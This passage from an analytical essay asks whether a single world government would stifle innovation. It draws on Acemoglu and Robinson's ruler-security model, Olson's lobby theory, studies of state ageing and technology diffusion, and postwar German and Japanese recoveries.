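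The cost of replacing a ruler is a share of output and varies by chance. It can be negative if the ruler is so incompetent that removal is a gain. The average cost is *µ* for a ruler who has innovated and *γµ* for one who has not, where *γ* is at least 1. So *µ* measures how secure the ruler is, and *γ* measures how much of that security innovation destroys. The actual cost is equally likely to take any value from half of output below the average to half of output above it.

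Citizens remove a ruler who has innovated only if the cost is negative. They remove a ruler who has blocked the innovation whenever the cost is less than *α* − 1, which is what they gain from a successor who adopts it. The chances of keeping power are therefore

*½ + µ* after innovating, and *½ + γµ − (α − 1)* after blocking,

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. Innovation also makes office worth *α* times as much, since there is more to tax. The ruler adopts the innovation if *α* times the first chance is at least as large as the second.

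Suppose an innovation would raise output by 20 percent, so that *α* is 1.2, and let *γ* be 3. The table shows what rulers with different degrees of security would do. The payoffs are multiples of the value of holding office with the old technology.

| Security (*µ*) | Chance of keeping power after innovating | Chance of keeping power after blocking | Payoff from innovating | Payoff from blocking | Choice |
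|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 | Innovate |
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.60 | Innovate |
| 0.2 | 70% | 90% | 0.84 | 0.90 | Block |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 0.96 | 1.00 | Block |
| 0.4 | 90% | 100% | 1.08 | 1.00 | Innovate |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.20 | 1.00 | Innovate |

A ruler with no security must innovate, because citizens would otherwise replace them with someone who would. A completely secure ruler innovates to collect more tax. In between, from about 0.17 to 0.33 in this example, the ruler blocks innovation. More political competition can therefore help or harm innovation, depending on how much competition there already was.

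Growth can continue even when rulers block innovation. At a security of 0.2, citizens remove a blocking ruler in one period out of ten, and the successor adopts the innovation, so the economy still grows occasionally. At 0.3, citizens never remove a ruler who blocks. The ruler keeps blocking because only change could threaten their position, and the economy never grows again.

### Railways and revolution

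Acemoglu and Robinson used the model to explain why some countries industrialised sooner than others. In the United States, strong competition kept politicians from blocking industry. In Britain, the House of Lords protected the landed aristocracy, which gave up power so gradually that it had little to fear. Prussia's landowners opposed industry in the east for much of the early nineteenth century, but became more favourable after 1850, when an alliance with industrialists secured their position.

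The rulers of Russia and Austria feared that industry would weaken their hold on power, and they were strong enough to block it. Russia built hardly any railways under Nicholas I, whose finance minister complained that they encouraged "frequent and useless travel". Francis I of Austria refused a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Defeat in the Crimean War then convinced Russia's next tsar that backwardness was dangerous, and he built railways and freed the serfs. The earlier fears were reasonable, since the new industrial workers helped make the revolution of 1905.

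The historian Karl Wittfogel argued that empires like the Ottoman stagnated because their rulers were too secure, which would contradict the model. But Ottoman sultans were often deposed and sometimes killed. Selim III began to reform the army, taxes and economy in the 1790s, and in 1807 the groups that stood to lose united to depose him. His fate suggests that the sultans belonged in the middle of the table.

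All these cases fit the model, partly because Acemoglu and Robinson already knew the outcomes. Nobody has measured on a common scale how secure Nicholas I and the British aristocracy were. If Russia had industrialised early, one could have called the tsar secure and counted Russia as support for the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson present their history as an interpretation and say later research should develop better measures of political competition.

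### How secure would a world ruler be?

A singleton that could suppress every threat, whatever anyone invented, would belong in the last row of the table. If its ruler wanted more revenue, they would welcome every useful invention. They could also overrule the guilds and unions that Mokyr expected to stop progress, because those groups could not retaliate. On this reading, a completely secure world government might innovate more than many governments do today.

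A ruler's security depends on technology. A way to communicate in secret would threaten a ruler who controls the world through surveillance, while a better cancer drug would not. The simplest response is to ban secret communication and permit the drug. Early nineteenth-century Prussia did something similar when it supported industries with military uses and distrusted railways. But inventors and rulers often fail to foresee how people will use a technology, so a cautious ruler might ban whole fields of research.

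A ruler who is completely safe under the old technology should adopt a new one only if the gain makes up for the added risk of overthrow. In the model, a 20 percent increase in output justifies a risk of up to 17 percent, and a doubling justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Very productive inventions would therefore tempt such a ruler, though they might also be the most disruptive.

Rulers who care about something besides revenue would be more cautious. Acemoglu and Robinson added to the model a benefit of office that does not grow with technology, such as landowners' income from serf labour, and found that it makes blocking more likely. If half the value of office comes from such a benefit, an innovation that raises output by 20 percent raises the value of office by only 10 percent, and the risk a ruler would accept falls to about 9 percent. The same would apply to a ruler whose main purpose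 is to impose a doctrine, because economic growth does not make imposing it more rewarding. Fixed values could therefore lead to stagnation even without hostility to technology.

A world ruler who was only partly secure would also lack the foreign enemies that have sometimes forced rulers to modernise. Acemoglu and Robinson extended the model to include a country that might invade and is more likely to succeed if the ruler has fallen behind. In the earlier example, the ruler with a security of 0.2 blocks the innovation when there is no threat. If the chance of conquest is one in three after blocking and one in five after innovating, the same ruler innovates, because the payoff is 0.67 from innovating and 0.60 from blocking.

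A much weaker enemy would have the same effect. If innovation removed the danger entirely, a 7 percent chance of conquest would be enough to change this ruler's mind, and with the numbers in the table, 12 percent would be enough for any ruler. So a ruler who innovates could start blocking innovation if even a fairly weak rival disappeared.

The end of external competition could also make the ruler more secure, because foreign governments could no longer arm the opposition and lost wars could no longer discredit the regime. Acemoglu and Robinson thought that the Crimean defeat had probably weakened the tsar at home as well as frightening him. Ending external competition would therefore remove one reason to innovate, but it would also bring some rulers closer to being secure enough to innovate without that reason. The model cannot predict which effect would be larger.

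Losing office might also be worse under a single global order. Deposed rulers today can sometimes go into exile, but a deposed world ruler would have to live under the winner's government. A world ruler might therefore take fewer risks while in office.

A global democracy with real competition for office would start near the top of the table, where leaders innovate because voters can replace them. If it slid into dictatorship, its leaders would have to pass through the middle of the table before they became completely secure. A dictator in the middle might block inventions, such as better surveillance, that would have made further innovation safe.

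## What the statistics show about lobbies, age and rivalry

If Olson was right, countries whose institutions have survived intact for a long time should grow more slowly than countries that have recently been through an upheaval. Economists and political scientists have been testing this since the early 1980s by comparing growth rates. Others later studied whether old states are more likely to fall, and whether countries adopt technology faster when they have strong rivals.

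### Stability and growth

Olson's theory is that stability lets organised groups accumulate, and that those groups then slow growth. *Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman, 2007) reports that Olson tested both steps on the American states, using union membership to measure organisation. He counted a state's age from the year it became a state, except that he counted the defeated Confederate states from the end of the Civil War, on the view that their institutions had been rebuilt afterwards. He found that older states had more union members and grew more slowly, and that states with more union members had slower income growth.

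He counts the South as young, which could produce this result even if lobbies had no effect. The southern states were poorer than the rest, and poor regions can grow quickly by adopting what richer ones already use. His test will therefore tend to find that young states grow faster.

Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works that tested the theory and concluded that they "generally but certainly not universally" supported it. Regressions and case studies of single countries were about equally favourable. But only a handful of studies tested whether groups accumulate over time. Most related stability directly to growth without measuring lobbies. Many also compared the same countries or the same American states, so the review covers far fewer than 50 independent tests.

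Lane and Ersson (1986), in *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, studied growth in 24 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, between 1960 and 1983, using an index of how long each country's political structure had lasted without a break. Countries that were poorer in 1957 grew faster, but starting income alone explained less than half of the differences in growth. Starting income and the index together explained considerably more, and the index was the better predictor of the two. This held after they allowed for the size of the service sector and for public spending.

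Lane and Ersson then looked at unions and found only weak relationships with growth. Growth was slightly slower where more workers belonged to unions and slightly faster where the unions were centralised, as Olson's idea of an encompassing interest would suggest. In the later years, the relationship with membership had almost disappeared. They asked what their index measured, if neither wealth nor unions could explain its success.

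Catch-up growth may be part of the answer. The five fastest-growing countries were Japan, Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. Each had been through a war, a coup or a dictatorship within living memory, but they had also started poor, and a single income figure from 1957 may not capture how much they still had to copy from richer countries. West Germany, where Olson thought defeat had removed the lobbies, was in the slowest group, with Britain and Switzerland. Growth rates were also unsteady. A country's growth in the 1960s predicted only about a quarter of the variation in growth over the following 13 years, although institutions had hardly changed.

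Years of stability are a poor measure of lobbying. Stability also makes savings and contracts safer, which encourages investment and could hide the damage lobbies do to growth. Long-stable countries also tend to be rich, with less technology left to copy from others, which slows their growth and could make the damage look worse than it is. And two equally stable countries may have very different lobbies. One may have hundreds of narrow ones, while the other has a few that represent nearly everyone, as Sweden did.

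The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn ran a better test by studying new technologies that compete with older ones, where an existing industry has something to lose. According to *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021), they estimated that the effect of lobbies equalled half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. They inferred the influence of lobbies from each country's institutions rather than counting lobbies. Their estimate supports Olson's second step, that lobbies slow change, but is not evidence on whether lobbies accumulate with age.

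The clearest negative result comes from the American states, where Olson began, using data from the 1960s. Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, used data for the whole twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly, other things being equal. They also found that younger states typically had relatively large governments, although Olson's theory might lead one to expect small ones.

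Migration makes the states hard to compare. Suppose income per person grows equally fast in Arizona and New York, but Arizona's population grows by 3 percent a year and New York's doesn't grow. Arizona's total income then grows about 3 percentage points faster. This gap is evidence for Olson if people left New York because its unions and licensing boards had shut them out of good jobs, but not if they left for warmer winters. Oates and Wallis's test supported Olson only when they attributed all migration to the forces he described.

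Oates and Wallis's result is mildly reassuring about the regions of a global order, if goods and people could move between them as freely as they do between American states. It provides no evidence about a central government, because all the American states have the same one.

### Rot without lobbies

A society might also become rigid without anyone wanting it to, as the economist Robin Hanson suggested in *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Software is his clearest example. Programmers can change one part of a new program without disturbing the rest. As they add features and adapt it to new machines, they create more connections between the parts, so each change is more likely to cause trouble elsewhere. If every connection carries a 10 percent chance that a change will cause a fault, programmers can safely change a part with two connections 81 percent of the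 time, but a part with 20 connections only 12 percent. They can reorganise the code to make it flexible again for a while, but they almost always end up discarding a large program and writing a new one.

Hanson thinks legal systems decay in the same way. The emperor Justinian reorganised and simplified Roman law in the sixth century, much as programmers reorganise old code. A legal system can become too complicated even if every rule has a sensible purpose and nobody profits from the complexity, so a world government with well-meaning officials and no lobbies could still decay. Hanson also thinks this decay could begin without a world government. Officials in different countries already follow similar policies on medicine, finance, aviation and nuclear power, because they belong to the same international circles and are reluctant to move far from the consensus.

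Some complex systems do not rot, however. Life on Earth keeps producing new forms although individual organisms age and die, and industries with many competing firms keep innovating although individual firms slow down. In both cases new parts replace old ones. Hanson did not claim to know whether a global order would be more like an industry or a single firm, and he asked whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot. The comparison with software is worrying because a company can run its old program while it writes the new one, but a global order would have nowhere outside itself to build a successor.

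In late 2023, Hanson added a reference to *The vulnerability of aging states* by Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues (2023), which used survival analysis to study how a state's risk of ending changes with age. For each age, this method compares the number of states that ended with the number that had lasted that long. The risk rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off. The study used a database of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and a second database of 291 polities gave similar results, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). A person's risk of dying rises much faster with age, doubling about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

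The levelling off does not prove that states stop ageing. Fragile states tend to end early, so those that reach 200 years are unusually sturdy. Each could still be growing weaker while the average risk stays the same, because the weakest keep dropping out. Such selection would also make ageing harder to detect among younger states, so it cannot explain why their risk rises.

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) reports that Arbesman's earlier study of 42 ancient empires found an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The newer sample is nearly eight times as large, so it is better at detecting a gradual change. But Arbesman studied only empires, which may age differently from smaller states.

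A harder problem is how to define the end of a state. Kemp, who built the main database, counts the fall of a whole society as an ending, but also Rome's change from republic to empire and the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another. The dates are rough, and he wants a future version to separate real collapses from changes of ruler. The distinction matters because a coup that brings in a more vigorous dynasty may renew a society. The results therefore show that older regimes were more likely to lose power, but not that the societies under them had stopped adapting.

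How quickly a society recovers from a crisis is more direct evidence of whether it can still adapt. Resilience reports that the Pueblo farmers of what is now the southwestern United States went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and that each recovery was slower than the one before. This fits Hanson's idea, but the evidence covers only four crises in one region. Inequality, quarrels among the elite or damage to the land could explain the slower recoveries just as well as tangled institutions could.

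The risk that a modern government will fail changes with age in different ways in different countries. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long political systems last in Africa, found that in some countries the risk started high, fell, and then rose again as the system aged. More than 70 percent of these countries ranked as seriously or extremely fragile.

Firms provide a much larger sample than states. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. A company's chance of disappearing in a given year was about the same whatever its age. In every sector, about half of the companies disappeared within roughly ten years. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45 percent of the disappearances, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8 percent. Neither the rate of disappearance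 through mergers nor the rate from other causes changed much with age.

Daepp and colleagues measured age from the first year a company reported sales in their database, so a company founded in 1900 and listed in 1980 counted as new, which could hide an effect of true age. Companies can also decay with age even if their death rate stays constant, and Hanson cites evidence that older firms grow more slowly. A merger can rescue an ageing company by giving it new managers, but only if another company exists to buy it.

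*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of farming states in the Old World, in which a state's population grows until there are too few elite positions to go round and the state collapses. Growing neighbours annexed about 70 percent of states before they reached that point. The largest empires had few rivals capable of invading them, and all of them collapsed from within. Their safety from conquest did not make them last correspondingly longer.

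The simulation assumes that all farming states eventually collapse this way, so it cannot show that a global order would, but it does show how much the end of a state can depend on its neighbours. A stronger government can take over a small state that weakens. A global order has no neighbours, so new states would have to form inside it, and a government that could still suppress revolts might prevent that for a long time. A global order could therefore decay for much longer than past states did before it was replaced.

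### Rivalry and the spread of technology

Mokyr's theory implies that a country's rulers will accept more new technology when other countries threaten them. Milner and Solstad tested a version of this on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and computers, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured how fast each technology's use per person grew each year in each country. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a country would not appear to be falling behind if it sent fewer telegrams after people had telephones.

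They expected adoption to be faster when power was less concentrated, because no state could then feel safe. A state's share of world power was the average of its shares of six things: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. If *sᵢ* is the share of state *i* and there are *n* states, then

*concentration = √[(Σsᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]*

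The concentration of power among states can be measured on a scale from 0, when all states are equally powerful, to 1, when one state has all the power. Between 1820 and 2008 it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

Adoption was faster when power was more evenly spread. A fall in concentration from 0.28 to 0.24, a historically typical change, went with a rise in the yearly growth of adoption from 4.26 to 5.6 percent. Over 20 years, the higher rate would triple the use of a typical technology, while the lower rate would multiply it by about 2.3. Differences in democracy and war had smaller effects. The result held for great and minor powers, and inside and outside Europe.

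Technology adoption could also cause changes in the concentration of power. When more countries build steelworks and power stations, power becomes less concentrated by definition, because the measure includes steel and energy. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated the analysis without steel and energy, and the effect was slightly larger. They also ran a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one variable improve predictions of a second variable based on its own past. Past changes in concentration helped to predict adoption, but not the reverse.

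A Granger test can show that one change helps predict a later one, but not that it caused it. The spread of industry from Britain to many other countries during the nineteenth century, for example, could have both evened out power and sped up adoption, even if fear of rivals played no part. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that separating cause from effect in such broad trends will always be difficult.

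The study also has less data than it appears to. Its main analysis uses 82,567 observations, but concentration is the same for every country in a given year, so there are only 188 yearly values. Because power shifts slowly, each value is close to the last. When Milner and Solstad used yearly world averages, a fall of 0.04 in concentration was associated with adoption that was 1.4 percentage points faster, or 0.9 points after they allowed for the spread of democracy. They also counted the coalitions that great powers could form to outweigh the others. This measures rivalry more directly, but in the yearly data its link with adoption disappeared once they allowed for democracy (*Online Appendix*).

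The appendix also suggests that the effect is gradual. When Milner and Solstad controlled for the previous year's adoption, the immediate effect of concentration fell to between a fifth and a third of its earlier size. But faster adoption in one year carries over into the next, so the total effect over the following years is about as large as before, and most of it arrives within a decade. If this pattern held, adoption in a country that lost its rivals would slow down over several years.

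In Milner and Solstad's historical example, Sweden's parliament had by 1853 spent more than 25 years debating and rejecting public money for railways. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Parliament agreed to fund railways soon after the Crimean War broke out. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Their military use was already well known, so it was the sense of danger that had changed. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending nearly 15 percent of government revenue on building railways.

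Sweden is good evidence that foreign danger can overcome domestic resistance. It is weaker evidence that concentration matters, because concentration had fallen by only about 0.013 in the eight years before the war. In the main analysis, a change that small would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point. A war between nearby great powers probably alarmed the Swedes far more than a slight shift in the global balance of power.

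These findings all concern the adoption of existing technology. Most countries get about 90 percent or more of their technology-driven productivity growth from technology developed abroad, but a global order would have only its own inventions. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the pace of invention for their 20 technologies, but that is too few to rule one out. The effect of concentration on invention, which matters more here than its effect on adoption, therefore remains unknown.

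### From several powers to one

A global order would lie far outside the range of these data. The table applies Milner and Solstad's main estimate to imagined worlds of ten states, as if the relationship were linear.

| Distribution of power | Concentration | Predicted yearly growth in use per person |
|---|---|---|
| All ten states are equal | 0 | 13.7% |
| Four states have 20% each and six share the rest equally | 0.27 | 4.5% |
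| One state has 50% and nine share the rest equally | 0.44 | −1.3% |
| One state has 90% and nine share the rest equally | 0.89 | −16.2% |
| One state has everything | 1 | −19.9% |

The second row resembles the world for most of history, and its prediction is reasonable. The last row's prediction is absurd, because no society would abandon a fifth of its tractors and telephones every year just because it had no rivals. If only one state exists, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the measure is undefined.

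A global order would also remove some of the reasons why concentration might slow adoption. When a few powers are far ahead, weaker states may stop trying to catch up. The leaders may also agree to keep technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. A global order would have no outsiders to discourage or exclude. It would also avoid wars between states, which were more common in Milner and Solstad's data when power was evenly spread.

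Their theoretical model is more useful here than the straight line, because it includes the reason for fearing rivals. A government chooses how strongly to support a new technology, from *s* = 0, which blocks it, to *s* = 1. Firms that use the old technology offer the government money or political support to block the new one, and consumers offer the same to allow it. All three want the country to do well in disputes with other countries, and new technology helps with that. The government ends up choosing the *s* that gives the highest value of

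*3V(s) + F(s) + C(s)*

*V* is the benefit of the technology in foreign disputes, and it counts three times because the government, firms and consumers all care about it. As *s* rises, the policy's value to firms, *F*, falls and its value to consumers, *C*, increases.

Without foreign countries there are no foreign disputes, so *V* drops out. The government then supports the technology as long as consumers gain more from further support than firms lose. Adoption would be slower than in a world of rival countries, but it would not stop, and people would lose only the technologies whose main benefit was military.

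This outcome requires consumers to bargain as effectively as firms, and Olson thought that consumers rarely organise. If only firms pay the government, it maximises *2V + F*. While there are foreign rivals, *V* can still be large enough to overcome the firms' resistance, as it was in Sweden. Without rivals, only *F* is left, and *F* is highest when the government blocks the technology completely. The model leaves out the extra tax revenue from a richer economy, which would give even a world government under pressure from lobbies some reason to allow new technology.

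## Postwar recoveries and occupations as natural experiments

Comparisons of old and young states mix up many causes, but a lost war can change a country's institutions suddenly and from outside. Olson thought this happened in Germany and Japan, where dictatorship, defeat and occupation destroyed the old coalitions. He expected such countries to grow fast once order returned, then slow down as new coalitions formed. He expected Britain, which won the war with its lobbies intact, to grow slowly.

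The growth figures fit this prediction. Japan's output grew by about 9 percent a year between 1950 and 1973. West Germany's grew by nearly 8 percent a year in the 1950s, faster than anywhere else in Europe, according to *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008). The table shows the paper's comparison of West Germany with Britain. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

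| Average yearly growth | West Germany, 1950–60 | Britain, 1950–60 | West Germany, 1960–73 | Britain, 1960–73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 8.0% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Output per hour worked | 6.9% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Capital per hour worked | 4.6% | 3.4% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| TFP | 5.4% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

In 1950 an hour's work in West Germany produced 62 percent as much as in Britain, and by 1973 it produced 109 percent as much. This supports Olson only if the war and the occupiers destroyed the coalitions and the loss of the coalitions caused the growth.

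### Did the coalitions die?

In West Germany most of the old interest groups survived. Paqué (1994), in *The Causes of Post-War Slumps and Miracles*, concluded that the break was much less complete than Olson had assumed, because all the major interest groups quickly regained their old strength. They were also not much broader than before the war. This weakens a possible defense of Olson, that the new German lobbies did little harm because they were broad enough to have an encompassing interest in the economy.

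The occupation authorities in Germany brought back the trade unions of the Weimar Republic (1919–1933), some under the same leaders. As in the 1920s, about 16 industrial unions each faced an employers' association. Many of the people who had organised the war economy went on to run big business. The Americans split up the large Berlin banks, but the successors of Deutsche Bank kept a joint shadow board that approved large loans and shared out revenues, and the banks merged again after West Germany regained sovereignty in 1955. Heavy industry helped delay an antitrust law until 1957. The law banned most cartels but exempted industries that the government had regulated in the 1930s. Eichengreen and Ritschl noted in 2008 that the midwives' monopoly and the restrictions on pharmacies were still in force.

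The occupiers changed more in Japan. They removed about 200,000 people from public life, most of them military officers, and bought out the landlords who owned about a third of the farmland. They also dissolved the holding companies through which a few families had controlled the zaibatsu, the conglomerates that dominated Japanese industry. The landlords and the zaibatsu families never recovered their position. But the Americans designated 325 companies for possible breakup and split fewer than twenty. They divided the trading companies of Mitsui and Mitsubishi into hundreds of small firms, which had merged back into two by 1959. Most of the people they had purged were free to return to public life by 1952.

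Japan's civil service survived the occupation almost unchanged because the Americans governed through it. The wartime munitions ministry, renamed twice, guided industrial policy during the boom. Nobusuke Kishi, minister of commerce and industry when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, was prime minister by 1957. The occupation also created new lobbies. Union membership rose from almost nothing in 1945 to more than half of all employees in 1949, and farm cooperatives enrolled nearly every farmer.

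One German coalition did break up for good. The Allies dissolved IG Farben, the country's leading chemical company, because of its importance to the war economy. The old interests still had a say. Leading members of the West German government let business representatives negotiate the company's future, according to *Sovereignty tradeoffs between politics and the economy*. IG Farben was split into three large companies, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, and nine smaller ones. The big three soon absorbed most of the small ones, according to TU Freiberg's *A fresh start*, but remained separate from one another.

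The breakup of IG Farben is a better natural experiment than the fate of a whole country. The company did not expect it, and the Allies drew the new boundaries largely to match their occupation zones (Poege, *Competition and Innovation*, Duke University, 2022). Some fields of chemistry therefore became much less concentrated and others did not, for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. Poege found that patenting rose strongly in the fields where the breakup had reduced concentration. German firms with no connection to IG Farben were responsible for most of the increase. Olson would have expected this when a dominant group loses its hold, but it happened in one industry and cannot account for growth of 8 percent across the economy.

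### How far West Germany had fallen

Eichengreen and Ritschl used growth accounting to find out where the difference between West Germany and Britain came from. This method takes the growth of output per hour and subtracts the part that extra capital can explain:

*TFP growth = growth of output per hour − a × growth of capital per hour*

The weight *a* is capital's share of national income, about a third. For West Germany in the 1950s this gives 6.94 − 4.64/3, or about 5.4 percent a year.

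West German output per hour grew 4.6 percentage points a year faster than Britain's. Faster investment explains only 0.4 of these points, or 0.9 if one doubles the weight on capital, as some newer theories of growth suggest. Workers also left small, inefficient farms for industry, but this would have added only about 0.7 points even if they had produced nothing on the farms. That leaves at least 3 points unexplained. The loss of lobbies could be part of the explanation, but Eichengreen and Ritschl credit the economy's recovery from its collapse at the end of the war.

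Between 1944 and 1946, West German total factor productivity fell by more than two thirds, while Britain's fell by 12 percent. Most of the factories were still standing. Germany had built so many during the war that its western industrial capacity in 1948 was 13 percent higher than in 1936. But from mid-1944, Allied bombers had concentrated on power stations, synthetic fuel plants and railways, and factories could no longer get coal. In 1947 West German mines still produced only about half as much coal as in 1938. An economy like this can grow quickly just by getting its existing factories running again.

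By 1950 British TFP was within 5 percent of its 1944 level, while West German TFP was still about 32 percent below. Regaining that level in ten years would take growth of 3.9 percent a year, most of the 5.4 percent that West Germany achieved. The 3.9 percent figure is rough and probably too high, because long hours and slave labour had inflated German output in 1944.

The timing of the slowdown also favours this explanation. In the 1960s, West German TFP grew no faster than British TFP. Other estimates for that decade are somewhat higher but also show a slowdown. Olson thought lobbies took a long time to form, so a country that had really lost them should have kept its advantage for longer. German income per person also ended up close to the level projected from its 1900 to 1913 trend.

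Other economists have tested the reconstruction explanation on larger groups of countries. Rolf Dumke's *Reassessing the Wirtschaftswunder* (1990) compared 16 rich countries between 1950 and 1980, and found that both reconstruction and the chance to copy better technology contributed substantially to growth. Vonyó's *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (2008) followed the same countries over time, which gives more robust estimates than comparing them at a single point. It found that reconstruction explained most of the growth of the 1950s and 1960s in the core industrial countries, while economic modernisation mattered more in the poorer countries on the edge of the group.

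The economist Peter Temin disagreed. Comparing 15 Western European countries, he found that growth depended on how many people still worked in farming, and that the size of the wartime loss made no significant difference. Eichengreen and Ritschl reran his test for the 1950s and found that both mattered. West Germany still grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the equation predicted. When they measured the loss from 1941 to 1946 instead of from 1938 to 1948, the unexplained part fell to 0.6 points, and a different way of calculating growth rates cut it to less than 0.3. That leaves little for Olson's theory to explain, although with only 15 countries, such choices can change the results a lot.

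A harder problem is that the countries that lost the most output, such as Germany and Austria, also had the greatest political upheaval. A regression that attributes postwar growth to lost output may therefore include some of the effect of the upheaval. The survival of West Germany's lobbies is a better reason to doubt Olson's account of the country.

Japan's case is less clear. It had regained its prewar income per person by the mid-1950s but grew even faster in the 1960s, so reconstruction cannot fully explain the boom. The occupiers had also dismantled more of the old order there. But Japan's income per person in 1950 was only about a fifth of America's, so it had a great deal to copy from richer countries. Olson's theory and catch-up growth both predict a long boom, and we cannot tell from one country which was responsible.

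### Why the 1920s were different

Germany also lost the First World War, but no economic miracle followed. *Why the 1950s and not the 1920s?* (1996), a later chapter by Paqué, contrasts the fast growth and full employment of the 1950s with the slow, unsteady growth and persistent unemployment of the 1920s. Olson and the historians Knut Borchardt and Harold James attribute the difference to institutions, arguing that interest groups had much more influence in the Weimar Republic than in West Germany. Paqué replies that the groups were much the same in both decades, so they cannot explain such different results.

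He proposed instead that stable interest groups make an economy slow to adjust, which amplifies the effects of both good and bad luck. For example, if unions and employers set wages by a routine that changes slowly, wages lag behind a jump in productivity, so profits rise and firms hire more people. If productivity or export prices fall, wages stay too high and firms dismiss people. On this view, the same interest groups could have made the 1920s worse and the 1950s better.

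The victors also treated Germany differently the second time. In one of two new books discussed in Eichengreen's *The German Economic Miracle, Then and Now* (2025), Tobias Straumann argues that the recovery would not have lasted without the London Debt Agreement of 1953. The agreement committed West Germany to repaying its prewar foreign loans and its postwar loans from Western governments, but deferred the question of reparations until East and West Germany reunited. The negotiators remembered the reparations of 1921 and what had followed. Eichengreen thought this was only part of the explanation. With the Soviet Union threatening Western Europe, the victors urgently needed German industry, which they had not needed after the First World War.

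The other book, by Carl-Ludwig Holtfrerich, is about the currency reform of June 1948, which replaced roughly ten old marks with one new one. Holtfrerich shows that Edward Tenenbaum, a young American adviser to the military government, devised the reform, though Ludwig Erhard, the senior German economic official at the time, took credit for it for the rest of his career.

The currency reform and the London agreement left West Germany with very little public debt. It stayed below 25 percent of national income until the 1970s, while Britain's started at 175 percent. Britain owed so much abroad that its governments had to cut spending whenever growth increased imports. So defeat did relieve Germany of an old burden, its debt. A world government could cancel debts without losing a war, if it could overcome the creditors' opposition.

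The Western Allies rebuilt West Germany partly because they had a rival. A single global order would have no rival, so it would have less reason to help a region it had defeated, and that region might be left in the position of Germany in the 1920s.

### Could strong lobbies have helped?

Eichengreen had argued in the 1990s that strong interest groups were good for postwar European growth, provided they could coordinate. Suppose a steel company makes a large profit. The workers would be better off in ten years if they held back their wage demands and the owners spent the profit on a new mill, but the owners may pay themselves dividends instead. The owners would be glad to build the mill, but the workers may strike for higher wages once it is built. A large union can reassure the owners by committing its members to moderate wages, and a seat on the company's board lets it check that the owners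 are investing.

West Germany had institutions of this kind. A 1951 law put workers' representatives on the boards of coal and steel companies. In Britain, scores of unions competed for members, often within the same factory, so no single union could make such a promise. Charles Bean and Nicholas Crafts studied 137 British industries and found that TFP growth was up to one percentage point a year lower where workplaces had several unions. This fits Olson's theory, since small unions have little stake in the success of the whole.

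Eichengreen's later work with Ritschl casts doubt on how much the bargain contributed in Germany. Coal and steel had the most elaborate arrangements between workers and owners, yet they invested so little that there was an energy crisis in 1950, and the government had to tax other industries to pay for new mines and power stations. The miners won pay rises of 9 to 10 percent that year. The crisis began before the 1951 law, so it is not a fair test of board seats. But wage restraint had little effect until the mid-1950s. Unemployment began the decade at nearly 10 percent because of refugees arriving from the east, and in those early years it may have done as much as any agreement to hold wages down.

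Eichengreen and Ritschl nevertheless concluded that stable institutions had helped the recovery by making the economy predictable. They did not measure this effect, and similar institutions had not produced a recovery in the 1920s. The German case shows that an economy can grow very fast with powerful lobbies in place, at least while it is rebuilding and copying existing technology, which may depend less on good institutions than inventing does.

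### Napoleon's reforms in Germany

So much changed in Germany after 1945 that it is hard to isolate any one cause. An earlier occupation offers a cleaner comparison, because France ruled some German states between 1792 and 1815 and left others alone. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, 2011) uses this difference to test whether destroying an old order from outside leads to growth.

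The French attacked the kind of privileges that Olson wrote about. They abolished the guilds, which had delayed the use of new spinning and weaving machines in Cologne and Aachen, and replaced separate laws for nobles and commoners with a single civil code. Their armies chose territories to gain a defensible border and spread the Revolution, not for their economic prospects. Around 1800, hardly anyone could have known which regions would suit railways and steelworks.

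Acemoglu and Cantoni divided Germany into 19 territories and built an index of the average number of years that four reforms had been in force: the civil code, the abolition of serfdom, the conversion of feudal landholdings into ordinary property, and the abolition of guilds. In Brunswick, where the old dynasty returned after Napoleon's defeat and reversed most of the changes, the reforms had been in force for 6, 26, 25 and 7 years by 1850, which gives a score of 16. The Rhineland, which the French held for 19 years, scored about 50. The average was 32 for the occupied territories and 16 for the unoccupied ones west of the Elbe.

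With no reliable income figures for the period, they measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000.

| Share of people in towns | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 | 1875 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied territories | 8.1% | 11.8% | 15.0% | 28.7% | 43.6% |
| Unoccupied territories west of the Elbe | 7.7% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 22.2% | 35.6% |
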